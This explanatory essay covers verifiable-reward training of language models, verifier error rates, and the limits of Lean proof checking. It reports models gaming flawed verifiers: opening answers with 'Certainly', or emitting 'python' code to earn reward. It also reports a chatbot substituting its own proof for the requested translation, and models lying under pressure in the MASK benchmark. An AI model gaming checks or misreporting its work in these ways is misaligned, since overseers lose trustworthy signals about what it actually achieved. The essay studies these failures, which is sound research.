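# Which Claims Can Be Checked Cheaply, Which Never Will Be, and What That Means for Training Truthful AI

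## What it means to check a claim and why training depends on it

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that writes text a fragment at a time. Instead of writing rules for what it should say, developers train it by having it produce or predict text, measuring how good the result is, and adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve that measure. At first, they measured how closely the output resembled text that people had written. Developers have since added a second measure, whether the model's answer passes a check, so training now depends partly on which claims can be checked. A computer can check a sum in microseconds, but nobody can check in that way whether a diet lengthens life or whether a war was avoidable, so this kind of training helps much less with such questions.

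### Truth, honesty and the possibility of a check

A claim is a statement that something is true, such as "17 is a prime number" or "the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%." *Truthful AI* (2021), an early analysis of what it would take for AI systems to avoid falsehoods, uses a minimal idea of truth compatible with many philosophical theories, in which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Ground truth is the correct answer to compare a claim against, when such an answer exists and is available. A verifier is any procedure that takes a claim or answer and returns a verdict or score on its correctness. A program that compares two numbers is a verifier, and so is a clinical trial. Verifiers make mistakes, and even an unreliable procedure counts as one.

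Whether a claim is true, whether anyone could check it, and whether the check is cheap are separate questions. Julius Caesar either sneezed on his tenth birthday or did not, but no surviving evidence could show which. A trial with enough people over enough decades would largely settle whether a new diet lengthens life, but nobody can run that trial a million times while training a model. A cheap check, such as checking a sudoku grid, is fast, inexpensive, repeatable in large numbers and rarely wrong.

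Whether a claim can be checked also depends on who is checking it. *Truthful AI* gives the example of a hunter-gatherer who hears that birds evolved from dinosaurs. The claim is true, but the hunter-gatherer has no way to evaluate it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that a task can have a single correct output for every input even when that output can't feasibly be computed, so having exactly one right answer doesn't make a question easy.

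Truthfulness means saying what is true and avoiding what is false. Honesty means saying what one believes. In the definitions of *Truthful AI*, a system is truthful if whatever it states is true, honest if it believes whatever it states, and "undeluded" if whatever it believes is true. An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs will state falsehoods in good faith. (A system that has no beliefs and makes no statements satisfies all three definitions, which is why developers have to ask for informative answers as well.)

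Measurements also show that accuracy and honesty can diverge. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put AI models in situations that gave them a reason to state something false, then asked about the same matter in neutral terms to find out what each model believed. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Those models are now old and their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the result is a good reason not to treat a high accuracy score as a sign of honesty.

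Checking a model's answers directly tests its truthfulness but not its honesty, because a verifier compares an answer with ground truth and has no access to what the model believes. When researchers also lack that access, as they often do, honesty has no operational definition, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about eighty of every hundred claims they make with 80% confidence will turn out true. A verifier that returns only "right" or "wrong" does not measure calibration, because it gives a lucky guess the same mark as a correct claim the forecaster had good reason to be certain of.

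### From likeness to results

Training begins with imitation. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that during pre-training the model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that the fragment that actually came next becomes more probable. The likeliest continuation is therefore mostly true only where writers are mostly right. When many writers repeat a misconception, repeating it is a good prediction, and GPT-3, a model from 2020, would state that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

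Later stages have traditionally also relied on people. Developers train the model on good answers that people have written. They also ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and reward the first model for answers the second scores highly. This helps a lot with tone and usefulness, but it still rewards falsehoods that look right to the reader.

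Outcome-based training rewards a model for a correct final answer, regardless of wording. When a verifier gives the reward, the method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term from *Tulu 3* (2024), which published a complete training recipe for an open model. The recipe used about 30,000 prompts and gave 10 points for each answer that a checking program accepted and none for the rest. Half of the prompts were mathematics problems with known answers. The other half were instructions with constraints that a program could test, so the reward for those prompts did not depend on whether any claim was true.

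The Chinese company DeepSeek took the idea further in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It argued that a model trained to copy human reasoning cannot do better than the examples it copies, so it trained a model called R1-Zero without them. It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for meeting a minor formatting requirement, but did not grade the reasoning. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

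### One training step, with numbers

For example, a trainer might ask a model for the sum of all the multiples of 7 below 60, which is 252. The model answers eight times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ, and a program scores each attempt 1 if it ends in 252 and 0 otherwise. If three attempts are right, the average score is 3/8, or 0.375, so each right attempt is 0.625 above the average and each wrong one is 0.375 below it. The trainer then adjusts the model to make the above-average attempts more probable and the below-average ones less probable, in proportion to these differences. The adjustment applies to every word of an attempt, including any faulty reasoning that happened to end in 252.

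DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works this way with sixteen attempts per question, then divides each difference by the standard deviation of the marks, which measures how much the marks vary. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for marks of 0 and 1, the strength of the resulting push equals this standard deviation. With k right answers out of eight, it is √(k(8 − k))/8.

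| Right answers out of 8 | Group average | Right answer, relative to average | Wrong answer, relative to average | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |

A question such as whether Britain was right to go to war in 1914 has no verifier. The model can still produce eight answers, but the trainer has no basis for marking them. If the trainer gives every answer 0, or every answer 1, each mark equals the average and all eight differences are 0, as in the top and bottom rows. Marks from a coin toss would produce differences, but these would be unrelated to what the answers said, and the pushes would cancel out over many groups. To learn from the question, the model needs a score that varies with the quality of the answer, which requires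 a verifier or some substitute for one.

Training requires both a verifier and a model that succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, about two out of three groups of eight attempts will contain only wrong answers. Bay and Yearick estimate, from a model's success rates on some 215,000 mathematics problems, that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong and so teach nothing. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated the effect by training only on 190 problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The reward signal vanished, leaving mainly a penalty that holds the model close to its starting point. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards such questions and draws new ones until every question in the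 batch has mixed results. This step was the last addition to the system, and it raised the model's AIME score from 42 to 50.

### Asymmetry of verification

RLVR needs an enormous number of checks, so it is best suited to questions that are much easier to check than to answer. The AI researcher Jason Wei discussed this gap in a 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve because the solver has to try many candidates against the constraints, while a checker only has to read the rows, columns and boxes. Adding two 900-digit numbers involves almost no gap, because checking the sum more or less means doing the addition again. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Checking every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it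 benefits a population would take years.

*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap between finding an answer and checking one in web research. One of its questions asks for a video game from 1992, using only scattered facts about other games in the series. Finding the game means searching a very large space, but checking a candidate takes a handful of searches. On a set of such questions, one model, GLM-4.5, needed about 75 calls to its search tool to reach an answer and 18 to check one. On an easier set, it needed 17 and 11, and another model showed hardly any gap on that set. The advantage of checking over answering seems to grow with the difficulty of the search.

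It is not always obvious how much less work it takes to check an answer than to produce it, because an easy check may exist that nobody has found yet. The product of two large matrices can be checked with far less work than it takes to compute, although both Zeng and colleagues and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) cite matrix multiplication as a task in which checking offers no real saving. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that one can multiply both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. Each try misses an error at most half the time, so twenty tries with new random lists leave less than one chance in a million of missing it.

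More often, people make checking easier by doing some work in advance. In Wei's example, checking a solution to a competition problem takes skill without an answer key but only a glance with one. Test cases make code easier to check in the same way. DAPO went further and changed the problems themselves. Their answers came in forms such as (a + √b)/c, which programs often fail to compare correctly, so a language model rewrote each question to ask for the whole number a + b + c instead. This produced 17,000 problems that a very simple program can mark.

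Checking against an answer key still depends on earlier work, since somebody had to produce the key. The essay *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with their own test, such as a programming task that includes test cases, from problems that can be checked only with privileged information, such as the official answer. A sudoku is the first kind, since a computer could check a solution to a puzzle that nobody had solved before. Training with an answer key is limited to questions that somebody has already answered, although what the model learns from them may well help it with others.

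### Verifier's law

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scale:** many checks can run at the same time.
- **Low noise:** the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- **Continuous reward:** one can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

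Few tasks have the last property outright, but Wei notes that averaging many right-or-wrong marks yields a graded score, like the 3/8 above. The first property's name is a little misleading, because it requires agreement, and people have agreed on many things that were false.

Wei concludes from these properties that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He calls this verifier's law, but it is better treated as a hypothesis. "Proportional" has no exact meaning without a scale of verifiability, which Wei does not offer. His main evidence is that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, nearly all of which are easy to check. But he observes that a benchmark that is hard to check is unlikely to become popular, so the record contains few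 of the cases that could count against the law. Researchers also dispute whether the law implies a lower limit on how well AI can perform tasks that have no check.

DeepSeek's experience is better evidence because it shows how the speed and reliability of a check each affect training. Software engineering tasks can be checked, but each check took so long that DeepSeek made little use of reinforcement learning on them, and R1 improved only modestly on its predecessor at these tasks. DeepSeek had no reliable verifier for writing, so it used human-made examples. It also limited reinforcement learning on writing to a few hundred steps, because a model trained for longer against an unreliable score learns to raise the score without writing better.

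Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reached a similar view in *Verifiability*, a short essay of November 2025. He argues that conventional software automates what people can specify, while trained models automate what people can verify. A model can practise a task if the environment is resettable (a new attempt can start afresh), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each one). The last two conditions overlap with Wei's list. Resettability is an additional condition, since a doctor may learn how a treatment turned out but cannot return the patient to the first day and try another. For tasks that fail these conditions, Karpathy expects progress to depend on imitation or on whatever carries over from tasks that meet them.

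In a later talk, according to the notes in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy took the position that everything can be automated eventually and that verifiability mainly sets the order. That would follow if checks were missing only because nobody had built them yet. This was true of competition mathematics, where an answer key was enough, but it is plainly not true of Caesar's sneeze. Most of what people ask AI systems lies somewhere in between. The question is which of those answers are easy to check, and which of the others money or ingenuity could make easier to check.

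## What makes checking cheap, costly or impossible

How useful a claim is for training depends on how much each check costs, how long the verdict takes, how often the verdict is wrong, and whether the claim has a determinate answer. Money and ingenuity can often improve the first three, but they can't create a determinate answer where none exists.

| Claim | Cost of a check | Delay | Errors | Determinate answer? |
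|---|---|---|---|---|
| The multiples of 7 below 60 add up to 252 | Almost nothing | Microseconds | Almost none | Yes |
| This program sorts every list correctly | Small, using tests | Seconds | Tests miss some faults | Yes |
| The governing party will win the next election | Almost nothing | Up to several years | Very rare | Yes, after the vote |
| This diet lengthens life on average | A very large trial | Decades | Moderate | Yes |
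| Caesar sneezed on his tenth birthday | No check exists | – | – | Yes |
| Britain was right to go to war in 1914 | No agreed check exists | – | – | Disputed |

The essay *What Info Is Verifiable?* says that people in economics and law treat information as verifiable when many sources reliably give the same answer. A court can therefore enforce insurance against rain but not against feeling discouraged. But such agreement doesn't guarantee truth, since a totalitarian regime can get everyone to agree that it is kind.

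### What verifier errors do to training

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that a verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose that a share p of a model's answers are right and that each accepted answer earns a reward of 1. Right answers then contribute TPR × p to the average reward, and wrong answers contribute FPR × (1 − p):

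expected reward = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR)p

With a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, a verifier gives an expected reward of 0.3 + 0.6p, where p is the model's share of right answers. A model that is always wrong still gets 0.3. Raising p by ten percentage points adds 0.06 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 under a perfect verifier.

Subtracting the group's average removes the constant 0.3. In the earlier example with three right answers out of eight, this verifier multiplies the expected differences by 0.6, shrinking them from 0.625 and 0.375 to 0.375 and 0.225. That factor is TPR − FPR, which statisticians call Youden's index, or J.

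Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rate or Fate?* that, in a simplified model of GRPO, the sign of J determines whether training makes right answers more or less common. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the training signal but not its sign. If J is zero, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and the model learns nothing. If J is negative, training makes right answers rarer. This could happen with a panel of readers who share a misconception and mark the truth as wrong. Rad and colleagues also trained a small model to write Python using deliberately corrupted marks, and its accuracy rose or fell as the sign of J predicted.

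Their theory also implies that random errors only slow learning down, provided J stays positive. But training eventually stops, so slower learning means a worse model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that in Rad and colleagues' experiments a model trained with clean marks scored 20.8. At J = 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also found wrongful acceptances more harmful, on different benchmarks. Wrongly rejecting 10% of right answers lowered a GRPO-trained model's average from 48.4 to 47.8, and wrongly accepting 10% of wrong answers lowered it to 46.8.

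How much random marking error a model can tolerate in training depends on how the errors are distributed. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on 374 short programming problems and sometimes reversed every mark in a group of answers. Reversing 20% of the groups lowered scores by less than one percentage point, although the 95% confidence interval includes a loss of almost three. Reversed groups push the model the wrong way, but because the other 80% are intact, the average push keeps 0.6 of its strength. Reversing individual marks did more harm, lowering scores by 3 to 5 points at a rate of only 10%. Individual reversals also create false differences within groups whose answers were all right or all wrong, where the model had nothing to learn.

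That paper's title is too optimistic as a general rule. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that the supposedly all-wrong answer keys in some earlier studies contained many right answers. Models trained on truly wrong keys did 8–10% worse on mathematics benchmarks than models trained on clean ones. Gupta and Joshi also cite a Llama model whose training collapsed when 30% of marks were reversed, although J was still 0.4. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so these results don't establish a tolerance level for all models.

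Errors that a model can learn to exploit are more dangerous than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built specific faults into an otherwise perfect verifier. One version accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and mostly kept reasoning properly, but it stopped improving once nearly all its answers received full marks. Another version accepted any answer containing "python". The model trained with it learned to write code it could not run, followed by an arbitrary number. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound verifier.

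Wrongful rejections did less damage, even when they were very common. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to do the math in Chinese and then improved almost normally. A lower error rate also didn't guarantee a better result. One verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right number, while another accepted them on both sides. The first made fewer errors at the start but trained a worse model.

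The reward formula remains true in all these cases, but its rates depend on the model's current answers, which change during training. As a model finds more ways to pass with wrong answers, FPR climbs towards 1 and J shrinks. Switching to a different model can have the same effect, even without training against the verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers and 83% of a stronger model's. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) therefore includes in its definition of a good verifier that a model trained against it cannot systematically earn reward for false claims.

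Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what a trainer observes during RLVR is in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. Finding them takes outside information, such as an audit that checks some answers by a better method. A check that is too expensive to run on every answer can therefore still be useful. Egashira and colleagues found that using the perfect verifier on one training step in ten mostly fixed the stalled runs, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on one step in two.

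### Checks that work in one direction

In 1769, Leonhard Euler conjectured that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers can never add up to another fifth power. A computer search in 1966 found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, which anyone can confirm with a calculator. That one case refuted the conjecture, but no number of failed searches could have confirmed it. A mathematical proof can sometimes cover every case at once, but no such proof is available for a claim about every patient or every swan. By contrast, a single example can confirm a claim that something exists, such as a black swan, while failing to find one on a particular lake is very little evidence that none exist.

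Many practical verifiers are one-sided in this way. A program that fails a fair test is wrong, while one that passes may fail on an input that nobody tried. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured how far each verdict deserves trust, using the answers of two small Qwen models:

| Check | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers caught |
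|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests, CodeContests | 100% | 20–21% | 91% |
| Public tests, TACO | 100% | 65–67% | 83–88% |
| Constraint checks, logic puzzles | 100% | 73–78% | 35–56% |
| A model looking for errors, olympiad problems | 96–97% | 44–46% | 9–13% |

In the TACO row, the tests caught most wrong programs, yet most of the programs that passed were wrong. This happened because few programs were right to begin with. For the smaller model, the figures imply that only about 6 programs in 100 were right. The tests let through 12% of the other 94, or about 11, so wrong programs outnumbered right ones among those that passed. For the same reason, most of the answers a verifier passes can be wrong when the questions are hard, even if its J is good.

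Xu and colleagues' training method relies only on rejection, the trustworthy verdict. It makes rejected answers less probable and gives accepted ones no direct reward. It also scales each reduction by the share of the group that passed, so a group in which every answer failed has no effect. Such a group would otherwise steer the model away from its failures without indicating which answers are better. For the smaller model, the share of problems with at least one right answer in sixteen attempts averaged 46.9% before training, 48.9% after ordinary GRPO and 52.9% with the new method. The larger model showed a similar gain. Because a model can score higher on this measure by keeping its attempts varied, the result is weaker evidence that any single answer became more reliable.

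### When checking is harder than producing

Any verifier can become a very slow problem-solver by testing one guess after another. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that the gap between solving and checking is therefore the time the search takes, and that the P versus NP question is whether a cleverer method can always avoid that search. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Does this sudoku have a solution?" is in NP because a completed grid proves the "yes". Co-NP is the class in which every "no" has such a proof. "Is this sudoku impossible to solve?" is in co-NP because a completed grid proves the "no". For very large grids, nobody knows a kind of short proof that would always show that an impossible sudoku is impossible.

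The difficulty of checking also depends on how many right answers a question has. If there is only one, anyone who can produce it can check a proposed answer by comparing the two, so checking is never much harder than answering. This method doesn't work when there are many right answers, and *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that producing one can then be easier than judging a borderline case. For example, a computer can quickly produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two large primes, but someone who sees only the product may be unable to confirm that it has exactly two.

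AI safety researchers disagree about how much this matters when people hand work to AI systems. Optimists say nobody has to judge every possible answer. A client can ask for the two primes along with their product, and can send back any work that is too obscure to check. Someone who could never find a security flaw in a program can usually confirm one that another person or AI system points out. Sceptics reply that a system trying to deceive its client would choose work that looks clear. They add that fixing flaws one by one never shows that none remain, and that flaws nobody can recognise would go unnoticed even if they were common.

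Asking for evidence works well when a true claim has a short proof, as "this program has a flaw" usually does. It works much less well for "this program has no flaws", because that claim covers every possible input.

Experiments have found that language models are better at checking answers than at producing them, but the advantage is limited. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and they agreed with human markers more often than their steps had been correct. That is a low standard, because a model that approved every step would agree with the markers exactly as often as its steps were correct. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models were better at checking facts than at producing them only when their exposure to those facts in training fell within a certain range.

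### Missing information and missing facts

Some answers are unreliable because the model lacks information, and others because nothing settles which answer is right. Subhabrata Majumdar separates the two mathematically in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. The reliability ceiling, R\*, is the share of the uncertainty about the correct output that the prompt removes. The remaining gap has two parts:

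1 − R\* = δr + δu

Here δr is the part of the gap that more information could close, and δu is the part that no information could close because the answer depends on something with no fixed value. Suppose sixteen restaurants are equally likely to be the right recommendation, which is 4 bits of uncertainty (each bit halves the options). The request names a district with four of the restaurants, which removes 2 of the 4 bits, so R\* is 0.5. Opening hours would rule out two of those four, removing 1 more bit, so δr is 0.25. If the diner has no settled preference between the last two, δu is also 0.25.

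Majumdar sorts tasks into three classes:

- **Fully verifiable** (both parts are zero): the prompt determines the output, as in arithmetic or formal proofs.
- **Ideally verifiable** (only δr is above zero): more information would determine the output, as in factual questions or medical diagnosis.
- **Unverifiable** (δu is above zero): no information would determine the output, as in creative writing or "open-ended advice".

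The distinction shows when buying more data is pointless. Majumdar proves that when δu is above zero, no fixed verifier that sees only the prompt and the answer can be right for everyone, because people differ about which answers are acceptable. His evidence from benchmarks is weaker. The best scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum, which fits a permanent subjective gap, but unreliable scoring could produce the same pattern.

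Advice can contain predictions that can be checked, so not all of it belongs in the third class, unverifiable claims. "Take up swimming for your back" includes a prediction that swimming will reduce pain. This can be tested, even if the result takes a year to appear and a proper trial to detect. The advice also includes a judgment that the relief is worth the time, and whether that is true may depend on the person.

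Caesar's sneeze does not fit the scheme either. Majumdar defines resolvable information as information that exists and that someone could in principle supply, and unresolvable information as subjective. Whether Caesar sneezed is not subjective, but the information no longer exists. The scheme needs the earlier distinction between whether a claim is true and whether anyone could check it. Four barriers in principle then remain, however much anyone is willing to spend:

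- **No deciding procedure:** no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.
- **Erased evidence:** an event happened or did not, but every trace that could distinguish the two has gone.
- **An unobservable alternative:** a patient who took a drug cannot also be observed, over the same months, not having taken it.
- **No determinate fact:** nothing in the world settles which of two answers is correct, as may be the case with some questions of taste.

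### Truths that nobody could know

A short proof suggests that there are truths nobody could know, however much time, luck and resources they had. The logician Frederic Fitch published it in 1963. He had received it in 1945 from an anonymous referee, whom scholars identified sixty years later as Alonzo Church, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002). The proof counts a truth as known if somebody knows it at some time. It begins by supposing that somebody could know each truth, and that there is some truth, p, that nobody ever knows.

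1. The statement "p, and nobody ever knows p" is then true.
2. By the first supposition, somebody could know that statement.
3. Anyone who knew it would know both halves, so they would know p.
4. Whatever a person knows is true, so the second half would be true as well, and nobody would ever know p.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so nobody could know the statement, and step 2 is false.

The two suppositions therefore cannot both be true. If every truth is knowable, then each truth is known by somebody at some time, which is absurd. Suppose someone empties a jar of coins without counting them and no record survives. The number of coins was odd or even, and nobody will ever know which.

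Philosophers who want to keep the principle that all truths are knowable have attacked several steps of the proof. Robert Nozick denied that knowing a combined statement means knowing each half, but later versions of the proof do without that assumption. Timothy Williamson pointed out that the last step, from "no truth is unknown" to "every truth is known", fails in intuitionistic logic, which does not allow "it is not false that p" to establish p. But intuitionists must still accept that if nobody ever knows p, then p is false, so if nobody ever knows whether the number of coins in the jar was even or odd, it was neither. They answer that they can deny that every question gets decided without naming an undecided one. Jonathan Kvanvig objects that they have given no good reason to prefer this roundabout wording to the ordinary one.

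J. C. Beall gives the more radical reply that some contradictions about knowledge may be true, so step 5 does not follow. As evidence, Beall offers the sentence "nobody knows this sentence", which seems provable and therefore false, since anyone who proved it would know it. Neil Tennant instead restricts the principle to truths that somebody could know without contradiction. He avoids the paradox by conceding that the unrestricted principle is false, and critics call his restriction arbitrary.

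Philosophers disagree about whether the proof contains a mistake, but the simplest response is to reject the principle, which has little effect outside philosophy. The truths that the proof shows to be unknowable are peculiar. Someone who counted the coins before emptying the jar would have learned whether the number was even, but would also have made it false that nobody ever knows. The proof gives no reason to think that any particular question about medicine or history can't be checked.

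## Mathematics and code

Claims in mathematics and code are the easiest to check, because people can often state them so precisely that a machine can mark an answer without judgment. An answer key is enough for competition problems, but proofs and software can take many acceptable forms, so developers use proof checkers and test suites for those. Both can mark thousands of attempts without supervision, but people often claim more than these tools establish.

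### What a proof checker establishes

A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a proof written in a formal language follows by fixed rules from the axioms (the starting assumptions). Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to Taylor (2026) in *Lean for the working mathematician*, and AI systems can now translate a researcher's own papers into it.

Checking a proof takes much less work than finding one, though it is not always trivial. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that Buzzard's computer ran out of memory while checking it, and that he could check it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

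If Lean accepts a proof that uses only the standard axioms and skips no steps, the formal statement is almost certainly a theorem. The checker can have faults, and Lean's creator published an analysis of one in August 2026, but mistakes in writing the formal statement are much more likely.

Euclid proved that for every whole number n there is a prime larger than n. Suppose a model formalizes this as "for every n there is a number p such that, if p is larger than n, then p is prime". Anyone can prove this version by choosing p equal to n. Since n is not larger than itself, the condition never applies, and p doesn't have to be prime. Lean would correctly accept this one-line proof, which establishes nothing about primes. The same mistake in formalizing a famous conjecture could produce a statement that a beginner can prove.

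Other slips are easier to catch because they make the statement false, so no proof of it will pass the checker. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a natural-looking Lean version that is false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The dangerous mistakes are those that make a statement easier to prove, and a model rewarded for accepted proofs of its own statements would learn to make them. Trainers can avoid this by setting the statement in advance. A person then has to read it only once, however many attempted proofs the checker tests.

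Reading a formal statement even once can take a lot of work. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code that Lean's main library does not yet contain. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups (the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry), presents the same difficulty. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, that dozens of AI agents had produced a Lean version in 24 days. The work exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments that human readers had missed or left uncorrected.

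The meaning of Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptions that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked these carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But the proof would not reveal a definition that made the list too long, because the theorem would still be true and provable, just weaker than the one people wanted.

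### The theorem that was checked and the theorem that was announced

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an AI model, about 45% of them with Lean code. It soon withdrew three over a sign error, none of which had Lean code. The withdrawals fit the idea that formal checking catches mistakes, but they don't show how many of the other papers without Lean code contain errors, since people had not yet examined those papers in full.

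Lean code attached to a paper doesn't always prove the paper's main result. Buzzard counts 290 theorems in the release that have code, and for about 38 of them (13%), the code does not even state the main theorem. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. A reader who sees "checked in Lean" may still assume that the check covered the result named in the title.

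A more recent OpenAI release has a similar gap. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six papers about exotic four-spheres, spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere under continuous stretching but not under smooth stretching. Lean accepted a proof that at least one exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, which the Lean proof does not cover.

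The most widely reported case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and formalizing and checking it took another 17 hours. In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who dispute the credit for the September method, proved blowup with no outside force.

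Blowup with a force and blowup without one are different theorems. A fluid at rest stays at rest if no force acts on it, so blowup without a force requires a fluid that is already moving. Proving blowup with a force does not show that it can happen without one.

The word "smooth" is also essential. As OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* explains, any incompressible flow satisfies the equations if the outside force is defined as whatever makes them balance. A flow whose speed becomes infinite is therefore easy to describe, but the force would normally become infinite too. The hard part was designing a flow in which the enormous terms cancel and leave a smooth force. A formal statement that omitted the smoothness condition would be far easier to prove, and Lean would still accept the proof.

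The official prize problem has four versions, and proving any one of them resolves it. In two, smooth motion without an outside force always stays smooth, and in the other two, motion can break down when a force is allowed. OpenAI proved both breakdown versions, so Quanta Magazine's headline, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), is accurate. But the headline, the summary beneath it and OpenAI's own abstract all omit the force. A reader in September could easily have concluded that AI had proved the unforced result, two months before anyone announced a proof of it.

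Even when the theorem is exactly right, checking its proof in Lean doesn't show that the proof written in English is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code. At one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the nearest Lean result needs five and reaches its bound by a different calculation. They claim only that the Lean code can't show that the paper is right, and don't claim that the paper is wrong.

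They also gave a chatbot a deliberately faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, although the original expression equals 1. The chatbot was supposed to translate this argument into Lean, but it found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned its own valid proof. That proof establishes the theorem but misleads anyone who wants to know whether the written argument works. Rewarding a model for any proof that Lean accepts encourages this kind of substitution.

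Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a central result about prime numbers, has no English version to compare. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as enormous, says it exists only in Lean, and notes that mathematicians still have to extract its strategy. They can know the theorem is true well before they understand why.

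### What passing tests establish

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Suppose a program should identify leap years, and the tests use 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024. A program that accepts every year divisible by 4 passes them all, but it wrongly accepts 2100. Testing every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

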